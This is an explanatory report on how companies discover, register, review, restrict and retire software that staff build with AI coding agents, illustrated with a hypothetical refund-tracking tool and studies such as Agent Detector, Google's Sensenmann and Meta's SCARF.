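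Central IT can still use the list of agents to decide whom to interview. It could ask each regular user of a coding agent what they have built that still runs, and whether anyone else relies on it. Zimmermann and colleagues relied heavily on such interviews to find 99 shadow systems.

A company can also search for the software itself. Deng and colleagues located public projects through the settings folders that Claude Code leaves behind, and central IT could search its shared repositories the same way. Searching laptops would find more, including the analyst's source code, but would be more intrusive. Someone would then have to work out which projects are still in use.

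### Why behavior alone doesn't identify an agent

Home-made agents are harder to find than commercial ones because they have no product name. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows laptops that tries to find both kinds.

Agents are hard to identify by behavior alone because a lot of ordinary software behaves in a similar way. An agent stays connected to an online service and runs commands between messages. Similarly, when a programmer installs a component with npm, a common tool for the purpose, npm downloads files over an encrypted connection and may run commands to set them up.

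Canale and Soulis make the problem precise with what they call behavioral twins, two copies of a script that contacts an online service every five seconds and then runs a command. One copy contacts a language model and the other a public index of software packages. Both start the same processes and connect at the same times. A detector that relies only on behavior must classify both the same way, so it either raises a false alarm about the ordinary script or misses the agent.

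A detector that relies only on a program's observable behavior gives the same result for any two programs that behave identically, even if they are different software or contact different services.

The conclusion holds only for exact twins. A language model, for example, sends its reply in small pieces, and a more elaborate detector might recognize that pattern. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this and leave such a detector to later work. Their argument is strongest against simple rules about connections and commands.

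Agent Detector therefore labels a program a probable agent if it both connects to a language model and starts a command line or a similar tool. A simple chat program meets only the first condition, and npm meets only the second. The detector checks for the language model connection first. Windows records the numerical address at the other end of each connection, and the detector matches that address to website names the laptop has recently looked up, or to address ranges that an AI provider reserves for its service. It then compares the result with a catalog of 184 entries for AI services.

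The detector also looks for 39 known AI tools, their settings and traces of recent use. It runs every hour and doesn't read prompts, conversations or the contents of files. A typical scan took 154 milliseconds.

### How well the detector worked

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents and 9 ordinary workloads, and ran the whole set five times. Most of the agents contacted real AI services with invalid keys and sent harmless commands to the laptop, so no model took part. The ordinary workloads were three behavioral twins, five programming tasks such as installing a component, and a script that had inherited an AI-related setting but did not use AI.

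In the results below, a program counts as flagged if a method flagged it in at least three of the five runs. Precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents, and recall is the share of agents that the method flagged.

| Method | Agents flagged, of 12 | Ordinary workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% (0–26%) |
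| Behavior of script-running programs | 9 | 4 | 69% (39–91%) | 75% (43–95%) |
| Behavior of any program | 10 | 4 | 71% (42–92%) | 83% (52–98%) |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% (74–100%) | 100% (74–100%) |

These results are for scans with an ordinary user's rights. With administrator rights, the detector flagged 11 of the 12 agents, a recall of 92% (62–100%), and again raised no false alarms.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The detector found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the detector after earlier versions failed on five of the 21 test programs, so those five were no longer a fair test. And they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it, when it was easiest to identify.

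The sample is also very small. Even if the nine ordinary workloads were randomly selected office software, no false alarms among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to 34%. The more convincing result is that both behavioral rules flagged all three twins, while Agent Detector flagged none.

A separate experiment used an agent that contacted its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Of 40 scans at random moments, 15 reported the agent, or 38% (23–54%). If each hourly scan had an independent 38% chance of reporting the agent, the detector would have about a 90% chance of reporting it at least once in five scans (1 − 0.625^5 ≈ 0.90). This assumes the agent is working during all five scans, but an agent that works for ten minutes a day would usually be idle. The detector can also miss agents that work outside what it can observe.

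The detector would almost certainly miss the refund tracker, which runs on a hosting company's computers. If the nightly job ran on the analyst's laptop instead, a scan at the right moment could report a program that calls a language model. In the tests, the detector found a similar program in every run.

### Telling employees about monitoring

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window with the names of the tools, a link to the company's AI policy and an address for questions. The employee must tick a box to close the window, which returns every hour while the agent is still there. When Microsoft's system discovers local agents, users "are not notified or affected", according to Microsoft's deployment guidance, which Canale and Soulis quote.

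The case for a notice is that most people who use unapproved agents mean well and may not know that a policy exists. Silent monitoring gives central IT a list but doesn't give employees the information they need to follow the rules. But a notice interrupts people, including some who have done nothing wrong. If the detector mistakenly flagged a program on ten laptops, hourly notices would cause about 80 interruptions in an eight-hour day. Canale and Soulis didn't test whether the notice changes what employees do, and a ticked box doesn't prove that anyone read the text.

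An employer that scans without notices can still tell all its staff in advance what it scans for. In Europe the law largely requires this. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), employers have to tell staff what personal data they collect. Canale and Soulis add that French law forbids collecting personal information about employees with a device they weren't told about beforehand, and that companies with at least 50 employees must consult the works council before introducing such monitoring. Even a detector that reads no content can build up an hourly record of when someone works with an agent, so the employer should also limit how long it keeps the results.

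A sensible order would be to announce the scans, run them without notices for a few weeks to measure false alarms, and then show one notice for each newly found tool. Canale and Soulis also recommend a silent first phase. Repeating the notice every hour seems excessive once someone has acknowledged it.

A notice about unapproved agents would not reach the analyst, because central IT approved her agent. To find the refund tracker, the company would have to ask her separately whether she has built anything that other people use.

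### Registries and identities for agents

Large suppliers now sell registries that collect information about agents from many sources. Microsoft's Agent 365, for example, can import agents that staff have built on other companies' platforms, including Amazon's and Google's, and record each agent's origin, owner and tools. Microsoft (2026) reports that organizations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 between its launch in May 2026 and mid-November, but this figure doesn't show what share of their agents the registry covers.

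Counts from different products aren't comparable either. Palo Alto Networks' Agent Discovery creates a separate entry for each version of an agent on Amazon Bedrock, while Defender would have a single entry for an agent in 15 folders. A company that switched products could see its total jump even though its staff had built nothing new.

A registry can also create new risks. Under Microsoft's preview instructions, copying agents from Bedrock requires an access key with permission to run and delete agents as well as list them. Anyone who stole that key could do considerable damage. In November, Microsoft announced a preview of connections without stored keys for some platforms.

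A registry entry describes an agent, while an identity lets other systems recognize it. If an agent signs in to the payments system with an analyst's account, the system's log can't show whether the agent or the analyst issued a refund. If the agent has its own identity, the log can show this, and an administrator can shut the agent out without locking the analyst out too.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supports this approach, writing in August 2026 that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. The details are still developing. In February, NIST used *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) to ask companies how they might identify agents and what information about each one was essential. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth,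 2026) followed in October as the second post in a NIST series on the subject.

*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends stricter checks. Each agent would have a short-lived identity tied to facts that other systems can verify, such as a digital signature of its current code and model, and systems would check these facts before every critical operation. If someone altered an agent that pays refunds, its signature would no longer match, and the payments system could refuse the payment. This would suit an agent that moves money, but setting up and maintaining the signatures may be too much work for a small office tool.

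An agent can be registered without anyone having reviewed it. Microsoft says its network-monitoring product classifies the agents it finds as "managed" or "shadow" according to whether they have an identity in the company's directory. An approved agent would therefore count as shadow AI if it had no directory identity, while an agent that nobody had examined could count as managed. The product also needs special software on each laptop and must decrypt the web traffic it inspects.

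The refund tracker isn't an agent, so it would not belong in an agent registry. A company that buys one of these products will still need a register for the ordinary applications, scripts and scheduled jobs that its agents have written.

### What a register should record

The most important field is the name of someone who can decide what happens to the software. Microsoft's identity system for agents divides this responsibility between two people. A "sponsor" knows what the agent is for and decides whether the organization still needs it, while an "owner" manages its settings and credentials. Every agent must have a sponsor when someone creates it, but an owner is optional. In most registers, Microsoft's "sponsor" would be called the owner.

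The division makes sense for the refund tracker because the head of customer service knows whether her team needs it but probably couldn't cancel an access key. A programmer in central IT could do that, but wouldn't know that finance copies the monthly total. If nobody names a sponsor, Microsoft's system generally assigns the person creating the agent. That is convenient, but here it would have assigned the analyst, who left in June. The system also accepts some groups as sponsors, so responsibility can continue after one person leaves.

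A useful entry for the tracker could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Shows which refunds are overdue |
| Owner | Head of customer service, with a named deputy |
| Technical contact | A programmer who can cancel the key and stop the nightly job |
| Users | Customer service during calls, and finance for the monthly accounts |
| Data | Customers' names, order numbers, refund amounts and complaints |
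| Connections | The payments system, with what the key allows, and the language model that receives complaints |
| Location | Where the code, database, hosting account and nightly job are |
| Origin | The agent that wrote it, and a link to its description and test cases |
| Status | In use, with the dates of the last review and the next decision |
| Evidence | How central IT found it, and when the key was last active |

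The register should show where the company keeps the access key, but never the key itself, or the register would become a valuable target.

Software can fill in some of these fields. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that automatically adds AI systems from the records that monitoring products keep of calls to language models. This would be more reliable than waiting for people to fill in forms, but it would work only for systems that already send records to such a product, and the refund tracker doesn't. Monitoring records also wouldn't include the reason a refund to a closed bank account counts as overdue sooner. The company would do best to automatically update technical fields, such as the last use of a key, and ask people about purpose and users.

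Earlier versions of an entry are also useful because they show what has changed. Microsoft's inventory of agents keeps several snapshots of each agent over time. If the refund tracker's key could only read refunds in January but could issue them in April, a register that overwrote old entries would have no record of the change.

A reasonable rule would be to register software if it uses a credential, holds personal or confidential data, runs on a schedule or has users other than its builder. The refund tracker meets all four conditions. The script that renamed 400 product photographs doesn't need an entry, because its work is finished and nothing is still running. Registration should take a few minutes, since an employee who built a tool in an afternoon is unlikely to complete a long form.

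### How complete registers are

US federal agencies have to compile inventories of their AI uses. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported on 23 agencies, 20 of which had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 had given complete information about every use, and the other 15 inventories had gaps or errors. For example, some didn't show what stage a project had reached, and some included entries that turned out not to be AI.

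These findings concern the quality of the entries and don't measure how many uses the agencies left out. The inventories also change quickly. The same office reported in 2025 that 11 agencies had listed 32 uses of generative AI for 2023 and 282 for 2024. Better reporting may explain part of the increase, but an inventory that agencies update once a year would have been out of date for much of that time.

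Companies may have larger gaps. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's study in which security teams saw only about a third of the AI in their organizations. The vendor studied users of its own discovery product, who may have had more undiscovered AI than other companies.

A company can estimate how many agent-built tools it hasn't found by comparing two separate searches. Suppose a search of access keys finds 60 tools and a search of hosting accounts finds 40, with 20 tools on both lists. The company knows of 80 tools. The key search found half of the tools on the hosting list. If it also found half of all the tools in the company, there are about 120 in total, and about 40 were missed by both searches.

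Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make a tool more or less likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here, because a spreadsheet macro on somebody's laptop may have neither a key nor a hosting account. So the true number is probably higher than 120.

### Inventory duties in December 2026

The main legal duties to keep inventories don't mention agent-built software, but several can cover it because of the data it holds or the organization that uses it.

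| Rule | Who must follow it | What they must list |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organizations that handle personal data under EU law, with exemptions for some smaller ones | Their uses of personal data, including the purpose and who receives the data |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act, since January 2025 | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU | Their software, hardware and information, and their contracts with technology suppliers |
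| New York's cybersecurity regulation, inventory rule since November 2025 | Most financial companies licensed by the state's financial regulator | Their information systems, with details such as owner, location and sensitivity |
| White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 | Most US federal agencies | Their uses of AI, at least once a year |

If the GDPR's record-keeping duty applies to the mail-order company, the company's records should cover what the refund tracker does with customers' names and complaints, including that a language-model provider receives the complaints. The duty is the same whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The two financial rules also cover software and systems that hold no personal data.

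The EU's AI Act doesn't require employers to list every AI tool that staff use. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the EU has postponed most of those duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law, also softened the Act's rule on training. According to Canale and Soulis, employers that use AI systems once had to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff, and now have to take measures to support its development. A register may help an employer decide whom to train, but the rule doesn't require one.

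ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires an inventory of AI systems, according to Bandara and colleagues. The standard is voluntary, though a customer may require it in a contract. An inventory limited to AI systems could include the refund tracker because it uses a model to sort complaints. If the tracker sorted them with a list of keywords instead, the inventory could omit it, even though an agent would still have written all its code and it would have the same key to the payments system.

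## Reviewing agent-built software and limiting what it can reach

Once the refund tracker is in the register, somebody has to decide whether it may keep running and on what terms. The company could require a reviewer to examine and approve each tool before anyone uses it. Or it could let staff use their tools straight away, provided they build them on a platform that restricts every tool automatically, for example by letting only signed-in colleagues open the tool.

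Lenny Zeltser's *Security Governance at the Speed of Vibe Coding* favors the platform. Zeltser, a security executive, argues that approval gates don't work when people build software outside the process that leads to them. He compares the situation to Etsy, an online marketplace whose developers released code dozens of times a day. Its security team found that the same speed let them fix flaws in minutes. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Etsy's developers could repair their own code, but the analyst can't read hers.

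The case for approval is that a person has to judge some things a platform can't, such as who inside the company should see which refunds, or whether the tracker's total is right. Platform limits also don't apply to tools that staff host elsewhere, so mpt.solutions' *Your Marketing Team Is Now a Software Vendor* suggests blocking company devices from publishing to outside hosting services. The analyst could still publish from a home computer.

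### How quickly a review queue grows

Suppose staff at the mail-order company build 20 tools a week, each with 300 lines of code. Three programmers can each spare ten hours a week for review, and they read 100 lines an hour, the pace at which code inspectors work best. Each tool takes three hours to review, so all 20 would take 60 hours a week, but the programmers have only 30. They review ten tools a week, and the queue grows by ten. After 13 weeks, 130 tools are waiting, and an employee who submits a tool she built in an afternoon will wait about three months for a decision.

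Real numbers can be much higher. *Here comes the normies* (Coté, 2026) cites the car-rental company SIXT, which expected non-technical staff to build ten to fifteen solutions a month. They built about a thousand in roughly three months, or about 77 a week. At three hours each, reviewing them would take about 230 hours a week.

Reviewers may stop reviewing when they are given more code than they can read. mpt.solutions quotes an anonymous online commenter whose employer requires a business sponsor and a technical sponsor for every internal application. The business sponsors approve everything, and the technical sponsors won't read 5,000 generated lines a day on top of their own jobs. Reading them at 100 lines an hour would take 50 hours a day. This is only one comment, but the arithmetic makes it believable.

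The queue becomes manageable if most tools need little human attention. If two of the 20 weekly tools get three hours each, six get one hour each, and the other twelve get only automatic checks, the programmers need 12 hours. They have 18 left for changes to tools already in use.

### Sorting tools by what could go wrong

ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, proposes three risk levels in *Is Vibe Coding Ready for Prime Time*. Internal tools and dashboards are in the lowest level, where ISACA recommends a light review and no real customer data. Internal administration tools and connections between systems are in the middle level and need a human to review the code. Financial systems and regulated work are in the highest level.

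These categories overlap. The refund tracker is a dashboard, but it also connects two systems and uses payment data, so the analyst and a reviewer could reasonably put it in different levels. Specific facts about a tool are easier to agree on:

| Fact | Automatic checks only | One-hour review | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data handled | Public or invented | Customer names, orders or internal figures | Health records, bank details or pay |
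| Ability to change records | Reads only | Makes changes that are easy to undo | Moves money or deletes records |
| Exposure to outsiders | Colleagues only | Named suppliers or partners | Anyone on the internet |
| Users | The builder | Other colleagues | An essential process stops without it |
| Autonomy | Runs when a person asks | Follows fixed steps on a schedule | A model chooses the actions |

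The most serious answer should decide the tier. If the company averaged the answers, a tool that could pay out money might escape a full review because only one person used it.

Even if only colleagues can open the tracker's page and its access key can only read refunds, the tracker needs a one-hour review because it handles customers' names, has users in other departments and runs every night. In that hour, a programmer could read the code that handles the key, confirm where the complaints go and compare a few refunds with the correct answers.

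If the key could also issue refunds, the tracker would move to full review, even though its code and page hadn't changed. A security specialist would have to check every way someone could trigger a refund, including by signing in as a warehouse worker and sending the request directly. Replacing the key with a read-only one would take a few minutes and return the tracker to the middle tier. Central IT should therefore try to remove access a tool doesn't need before spending hours reviewing how the tool uses it.

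A tool's tier can also become outdated. If the analyst later lets a model decide which refunds to pay, the old approval shouldn't cover the new version. A platform can automatically send a tool back for review when the tool gains a new connection or permission, but a new group of users may be harder to detect.

### Instructions that make an agent's code safer

Companies can also try to prevent flaws while the agent is writing the code. Deng and colleagues had agents repeat the tasks behind 70 of the flaws from their audit, running each task three times under each of eight conditions. The standard condition used GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, and a short request of the kind a non-programmer might write. The other seven conditions each changed one part of this setup.

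| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned, of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54 | 25.7% |
| Request says the code should be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |
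| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 26.2% |

Asking for production-ready code and adding security instructions each cut the rate by more than half. Asking the agent to check its own work may not have helped, since differences of two or three percentage points could easily be chance. The middle model did much better than the weakest, but the strongest did no better than the middle one.

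The result for detailed instructions is the most surprising. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' records that the agents followed a detailed specification more literally and used less of their own judgment about security. A programmer who rewrites the analyst's request in technical language could therefore make her tool less safe unless he also specifies the security rules.

Asking for production-ready code reduced failures to apply unstated security rules from 24.2% to 6.1%. Adding security instructions also reduced these failures, but tasks that the agent had put off recurred in 28.6% of runs with or without the instructions. Chance also affected the results, since three identical attempts produced both safe and unsafe code in 22% of the combinations of task and condition.

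The experiment tested only whether a known flaw came back, so the agents may have introduced others. Every task had produced a flaw before, so ordinary requests would probably produce flaws less often. The experiment didn't test the two successful remedies together, but both are cheap, and central IT could build them into its platform so that the analyst wouldn't need to know about them.

### How far to trust an AI reviewer

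Having an agent review the code can also shorten the queue. In Deng and colleagues' audit, 44% of the AI auditors' distinct warnings were rejected in later checks. That is an upper limit on the share of false warnings, because an agent made most of the rejections and people did not recheck them.

That agent had tried to build a harmless attack for each suspected flaw, which made the remaining warnings much more useful. The researchers confirmed 92% of them. The audits took about 39 minutes of computing time per application. A company should therefore ask an AI reviewer to demonstrate a flaw on a test copy before a person spends time on it.

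Without such checks, AI can move the work to people. *Beyond Automation* (2026) found that AI help let security testers report more findings, but also increased the work of checking which were valid. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), the agents often mistook passwords loaded from a separate file, a standard practice, for passwords written into the code.

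Missed flaws are harder to measure. Deng and colleagues' method found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a practice application, but detection rates are much lower in tests on changes to real software.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 past changes that had introduced security flaws into large projects such as Firefox. Each model found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and all eight missed the same 23. The four best models were statistically tied, but their costs varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0% of the flaws at about $0.44 a review, while Grok 4.6 found 78.1% at $3.20 a review.

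In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation. OpenAI's specialized security tool lowered one model's detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, while Anthropic's raised another model's rate by 7.7 points at about ten times the typical cost.

A wrong explanation can be dangerous even when the reviewer rightly blocks a change. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, on 14 changes that each lacked a necessary security check. It blocked nine but identified the missing check in only three. If the analyst had her agent fix the problem CodeRabbit reported, the change might pass the next review with the real flaw still in place.

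Chen and colleagues' own reviewer identified the missing check in nine of the 14 flaws, but the comparison favors it because another version of the reviewer had originally discovered nine of the 14. The reviewer also wrongly blocked four or five of 50 safe changes, depending on the model. When Chen and colleagues repeated reviews of 44 changes, up to a quarter of the verdicts differed.

Ordinary mistakes may be even harder for AI reviewers to find. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best systems found about a third of 174 known defects in Python projects. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although the AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A reviewer can therefore seem helpful and still miss most defects. The other systems used older models such as GPT-5.2, so newer ones may do better. Pereira and colleagues recommend using AI to assist human reviewers rather than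 to decide whether a change is approved.

Experienced programmers had missed most of the flaws in these tests, and many were in software far more complicated than the refund tracker. A missing permission check in 300 lines is probably easier to find. But an AI reviewer with a 75% chance of finding each flaw would still miss at least one in 44% of tools that had two (1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44). A clean AI report could be enough for the lowest tier, where a missed flaw would do little damage, but not for a tool that can issue refunds.

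### What technical limits prevent

Technical limits reduce the damage from flaws that reviewers miss. Each one prevents a particular failure and leaves another possible:

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Company sign-in | A stranger opens the refund page | A colleague sees refunds that she has no reason to see |
| Private hosting by default | The analyst publishes the page by accident | She makes it public without understanding the consequences |
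| Short-lived, narrow credentials | A thief uses an old key, or a reporting tool issues refunds | The tool misuses the access it does have |
| Read-only copies of data | A faulty tool changes the real payment records | The copy leaks or is out of date |
| Approved connections | The nightly job sends complaints to an unknown service | An approved service receives more data than it needs |
| Logs tied to a person and an agent | Nobody can tell who or what issued a refund | Nobody reads the logs |
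| A way to stop a job | A faulty job runs for days after someone notices | It does damage before anyone notices |

Sign-in works best when the platform checks visitors before they reach the application. *Bridging 'I Want to Build' and 'I Want to Publish Safely'* describes such a system at the clothing-rental company airCloset, where its author, Tsuji, is chief technology officer. A program in front of every staff-built application looks for a valid company session and sends anyone without one to a sign-in page. This protects an application even if the agent wrote no sign-in code. The application must still decide what each signed-in person may do, and agents made the most mistakes in this step in Deng and colleagues' audit.

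A platform can also keep keys out of an application, so employees can't accidentally publish them with it. In Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI Vibe Coding Platform*, a design based on products that Cloudflare sells, the application sends its request without a key. The platform checks whether the application may contact that destination, adds the key and passes the request on. But anyone who takes control of the application can still send requests through the platform, so the key should allow as little as possible. A short-lived key wouldn't stop that attacker, because the platform would keep supplying new ones.

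Separating data is a stronger protection. At airCloset, staff-built applications share a database and an account that has no access to the databases behind other company systems. This separates the applications more convincingly from the rest of the company than from each other, because the account can open their whole database, and Tsuji's own worst case is the exposure of everything in it. Tsuji's description of different applications' data as physically unreachable from one another therefore seems too strong.

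The company could give the refund tracker a nightly copy of refund dates, amounts and order numbers, without customers' names. The tracker could then work without a key to the payments system. Its list would be up to a day old, which shouldn't matter for refunds that are already ten days late.

Cloudflare's design also limits how long an application can run and how many requests it can make per run, so a runaway loop stops even if no one notices it. At airCloset, the builder's agent can cancel a scheduled job or delete an application. The platform takes the builder's identity from her sign-in, so the agent can't delete a colleague's work by mistake. A company that copies this arrangement will also need an administrator who can stop the refund tracker when the analyst is on vacation.

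### What companies have built

Block, a financial technology company, gives staff a platform that supplies sign-in, data access and storage for applications that agents write. Block's *From Localhost to Launched* reports that weekly users grew from the low hundreds into the thousands in the three months after the platform launched in March 2026. Staff had built well over a thousand applications, and about four in five users worked outside engineering.

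Block's pilot also exposed a problem that access limits can't solve. An employee shared a polished dashboard that showed a convincing upward trend, but the numbers were wrong because of a mistake in how it sampled the data. Nothing in the building and publishing process had caught the mistake. The company then made it easier to connect applications to authoritative data and added a test framework to the standard template, so that the agent can't publish an application if a test fails. This is a sensible change, but someone who knows the work has to supply the correct answers for the tests.

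The e-commerce company Shopify limits what its staff can build on Quick, its internal platform. Quick launched in July 2025 and now hosts more than 50,000 sites, and over half of the company's employees have made at least one. Only employees can open the sites. Quick keeps the keys for AI services on its own server and doesn't allow scheduled jobs or custom server programs, so the refund tracker's nightly job couldn't run there.

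Quick has no site owners or separate permissions, so every employee can open every site and replace its files. That may be fine for a lunch poll, but would be a poor choice for a tool that handles customers' refunds. Some employees also publish code that other sites load directly. If someone replaced that code by mistake, or an attacker did so through a stolen account, every site that used it could change at once. Courtyard's *From a Slack link to production in under 48 hours* describes a copy of Quick that saves each published version, so staff can see what changed and restore an earlier version with a single command.

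Other companies are building similar platforms. Grab, which runs a ride-hailing and delivery app in Southeast Asia, has one called BriX that handles security and data connections for AI tools that employees first built on their laptops.

The figures from Block and Shopify measure adoption, not leaks, wrong payments or flaws per application. They show that many employees will use an approved place to build if it is easy, but not how many applications remain in private accounts. A company could estimate that by checking what share of the new tools found by its other searches are on the platform.

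## Retiring agent-built software

Suppose the payments provider adds its own report of overdue refunds, so the mail-order company no longer needs the refund tracker. Someone deletes the page, and the tracker seems to be gone as far as customer service can tell, but most of it still exists.

The access key works until someone cancels it in the payments system. The nightly job is separate from the page, so it keeps copying refunds into the database and sending customers' complaints to the language model. Customers' names remain in the database, in any spreadsheet a colleague exported, and perhaps in the hosting service's backups and the model provider's records. At the end of the month, finance has no total to copy into the accounts.

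Deleting everything at once could break the law. Companies generally have to keep accounting records for several years, and a company in a lawsuit may have to preserve anything relevant to the case. But where the GDPR applies, a company must not keep personal data longer than necessary. Someone therefore has to decide what to keep before anyone deletes the database.

Only 3% of the studies that Klotz and colleagues reviewed deal with retirement, but a few large technology companies have described how they retire their own software.

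### Retiring the refund tracker step by step

The order of the steps matters. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) warns that if engineers delete data before the code that writes it, the code may create new data that they then have to delete again. The mail-order company should therefore stop the nightly job before it empties the database. A full retirement could go like this:

1. Find out who uses the tracker and what depends on it. Central IT checks who has opened the page and when the key was last active, then asks customer service and finance what they do with the page. No log would show that someone copies a total by hand.
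2. Name one person to decide. Here it is the head of customer service, the tracker's owner in the register. She checks that the new report can do the same work, including the exception for closed bank accounts.
3. Warn the users. A notice on the page gives the closing date, the replacement and a person to contact. It should stay up for at least a month, so that finance sees it while preparing the accounts.
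4. Suspend the tracker in a way that is easy to undo. A programmer pauses the nightly job, disables the key without deleting it and replaces the page with a notice.
5. Export the records that the company must keep. These may include the monthly totals and a description of how the tracker calculated them. The payments system still has the original refunds, so a second copy of every customer's name is probably unnecessary.
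6. Revoke access. The programmer permanently cancels the key to the payments system and the one for the language model, and removes any other accounts that people or programs used to reach the tracker.
7. Delete the job, the page, the database and leftover copies, then close the hosting account. Central IT also asks the hosting service and the model provider how long they keep their own copies.
8. Check that nothing still runs. If the payments system records rejected attempts to use the old key at 2 a.m., another copy of the job exists somewhere.

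The hosting account is also a problem because it belongs to the analyst, who left in June. If she opened it with her company email address, central IT can reactivate the address and use it to reset the password. Otherwise, IT may have to ask her or the hosting service for help.

Suspending software can reveal users whom the logs and interviews missed. Microsoft's engineers used a crude version of this method before moving the company's servers to the cloud. They turned off servers that seemed inactive and waited for someone to complain, partly because they did not always know who owned the servers. Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* reports that about 15% of all machines were unused, more than the engineers had expected.

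A lack of complaints during a suspension is weaker evidence that software is unneeded if people use it only occasionally. If the company suspended the refund tracker for the first two weeks of a month, finance would not notice, because it needs the total only at the end of the month. A five-week suspension would always include a month-end, but might not include the end of the financial year.

The suspension also has to be reversible in practice. The nightly job copies only that day's refunds, so restarting it after five weeks would leave a gap unless someone loaded the refunds from the missing days. The programmer should test the restart before relying on it.

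Deleted software may also remain recoverable for a while. Microsoft says an administrator of its low-code platform can recover a manually deleted production environment for 28 days and other environments for seven. The company should keep the tracker's register entry, mark it as retired, and record where the exported files are and when someone should delete them.

### How Google and Meta delete unused software automatically

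Few organizations could follow eight steps for each of hundreds of small tools. Yet the results of Canale and Soulis's growth model depend heavily on how quickly an organization retires such tools. Google and Meta have automated much of the work of retiring their own software.

Google's Sensenmann system finds unused code to delete (Norman, 2023). It uses a map of which programs depend on which shared code, along with logs of each run of Google's internal programs, whether in a data center or on an employee's computer. Sensenmann keeps programs in active use and everything they depend on. If a program last ran more than a year ago, for example, it proposes deleting that program and any shared code that nothing else needs.

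Automated tests make unused code harder to identify. Google's test system runs tests even for code that nobody uses, so if test runs counted as use, Sensenmann, Google's tool for deleting unused code, could delete only untested code. It therefore tries to match each test to the code being tested, and keeps or deletes them together.

Meta's Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework (SCARF) covers unused data as well as unused code. For code, it combines a similar map with records of use, such as whether a web address still receives requests. For data, it checks whole types, such as a database table, rather than one person's record. It searches for code that refers to each type and counts how often live systems read that data, ignoring reads by backup systems.

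| | Google's code | Meta's code | Meta's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of disuse | No active program depends on it | No code in use depends on it, and logs show no activity | No code refers to it, and live systems do not read it |
| Approval | Engineers review the deletion | Engineers review it, except in some languages where SCARF can make the change itself | None required, but the responsible team receives a notice and can object |
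| Protection against mistakes | Engineers can restore the code from its version history | Reviewers can reject a deletion, and other safeguards look for errors in live systems | SCARF blocks access before deletion, and many systems have backups |
| Amount removed | Nearly 5% of Google's C++ code by April 2023 | More than 100 million lines in five years | 12.8 million types of data in a year |

Sensenmann was submitting more than 1,000 deletion changes a week. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) reports that SCARF deleted code through more than 370,000 change requests. These averaged about 270 lines each, which an engineer can reasonably review.

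Meta requires less approval for deleting data than for deleting code, even though data can be harder to restore. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) explains that SCARF, its removal system, couldn't work at Meta's scale if an engineer had to approve every action. Instead, SCARF sends the responsible team a ticket, waits, and then blocks all reads and writes to the data. If something breaks, engineers can restore access before any data is deleted. The method depends on the block lasting long enough for somebody to need the data, and on that person knowing whom to tell.

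SCARF also won't delete data if any code refers to it, even an old debugging script that nobody runs. SCARF's code-removal component may have to delete the script first. Engineers can override the system when they know that apparent use doesn't matter. For example, if a product that Meta is closing still receives one request a day, someone has to decide whether that request matters.

Both systems make mistakes. Meta acknowledges that some incorrect code deletions have reached its live products, and engineers occasionally find that SCARF has missed real use of data. The large totals show that automated deletion is possible, but neither company gives an error rate in these accounts, so we can't tell how safe it is. Google estimates that Sensenmann has paid for itself tens of times over in saved maintenance costs, but Google is assessing its own tool.

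### What most organizations lack

Google's developers keep most of their code in one enormous repository, and their build system records how the parts depend on each other. Norman recommends that organizations with a similar repository consider automatic deletion, but says the investment won't make sense everywhere. Meta has records of reads from its data systems, teams responsible for each type of data, and tools that work across the whole company. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025) says these company-wide tools may be unique, because companies more often keep such tools within individual product units. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) found little earlier research on removing code at an industrial scale.

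The mail-order company has none of this for the refund tracker. Even Meta's map of code and data would not show that finance depends on a number somebody copies by hand.

A smaller company can still block access before deleting data. If staff build on a central platform, the company can also record when people last opened each tool and which systems the tool contacts. SCARF can identify which employees use an internal tool so that someone can consult them before removing it, and a small company could do the same with a sign-in log.

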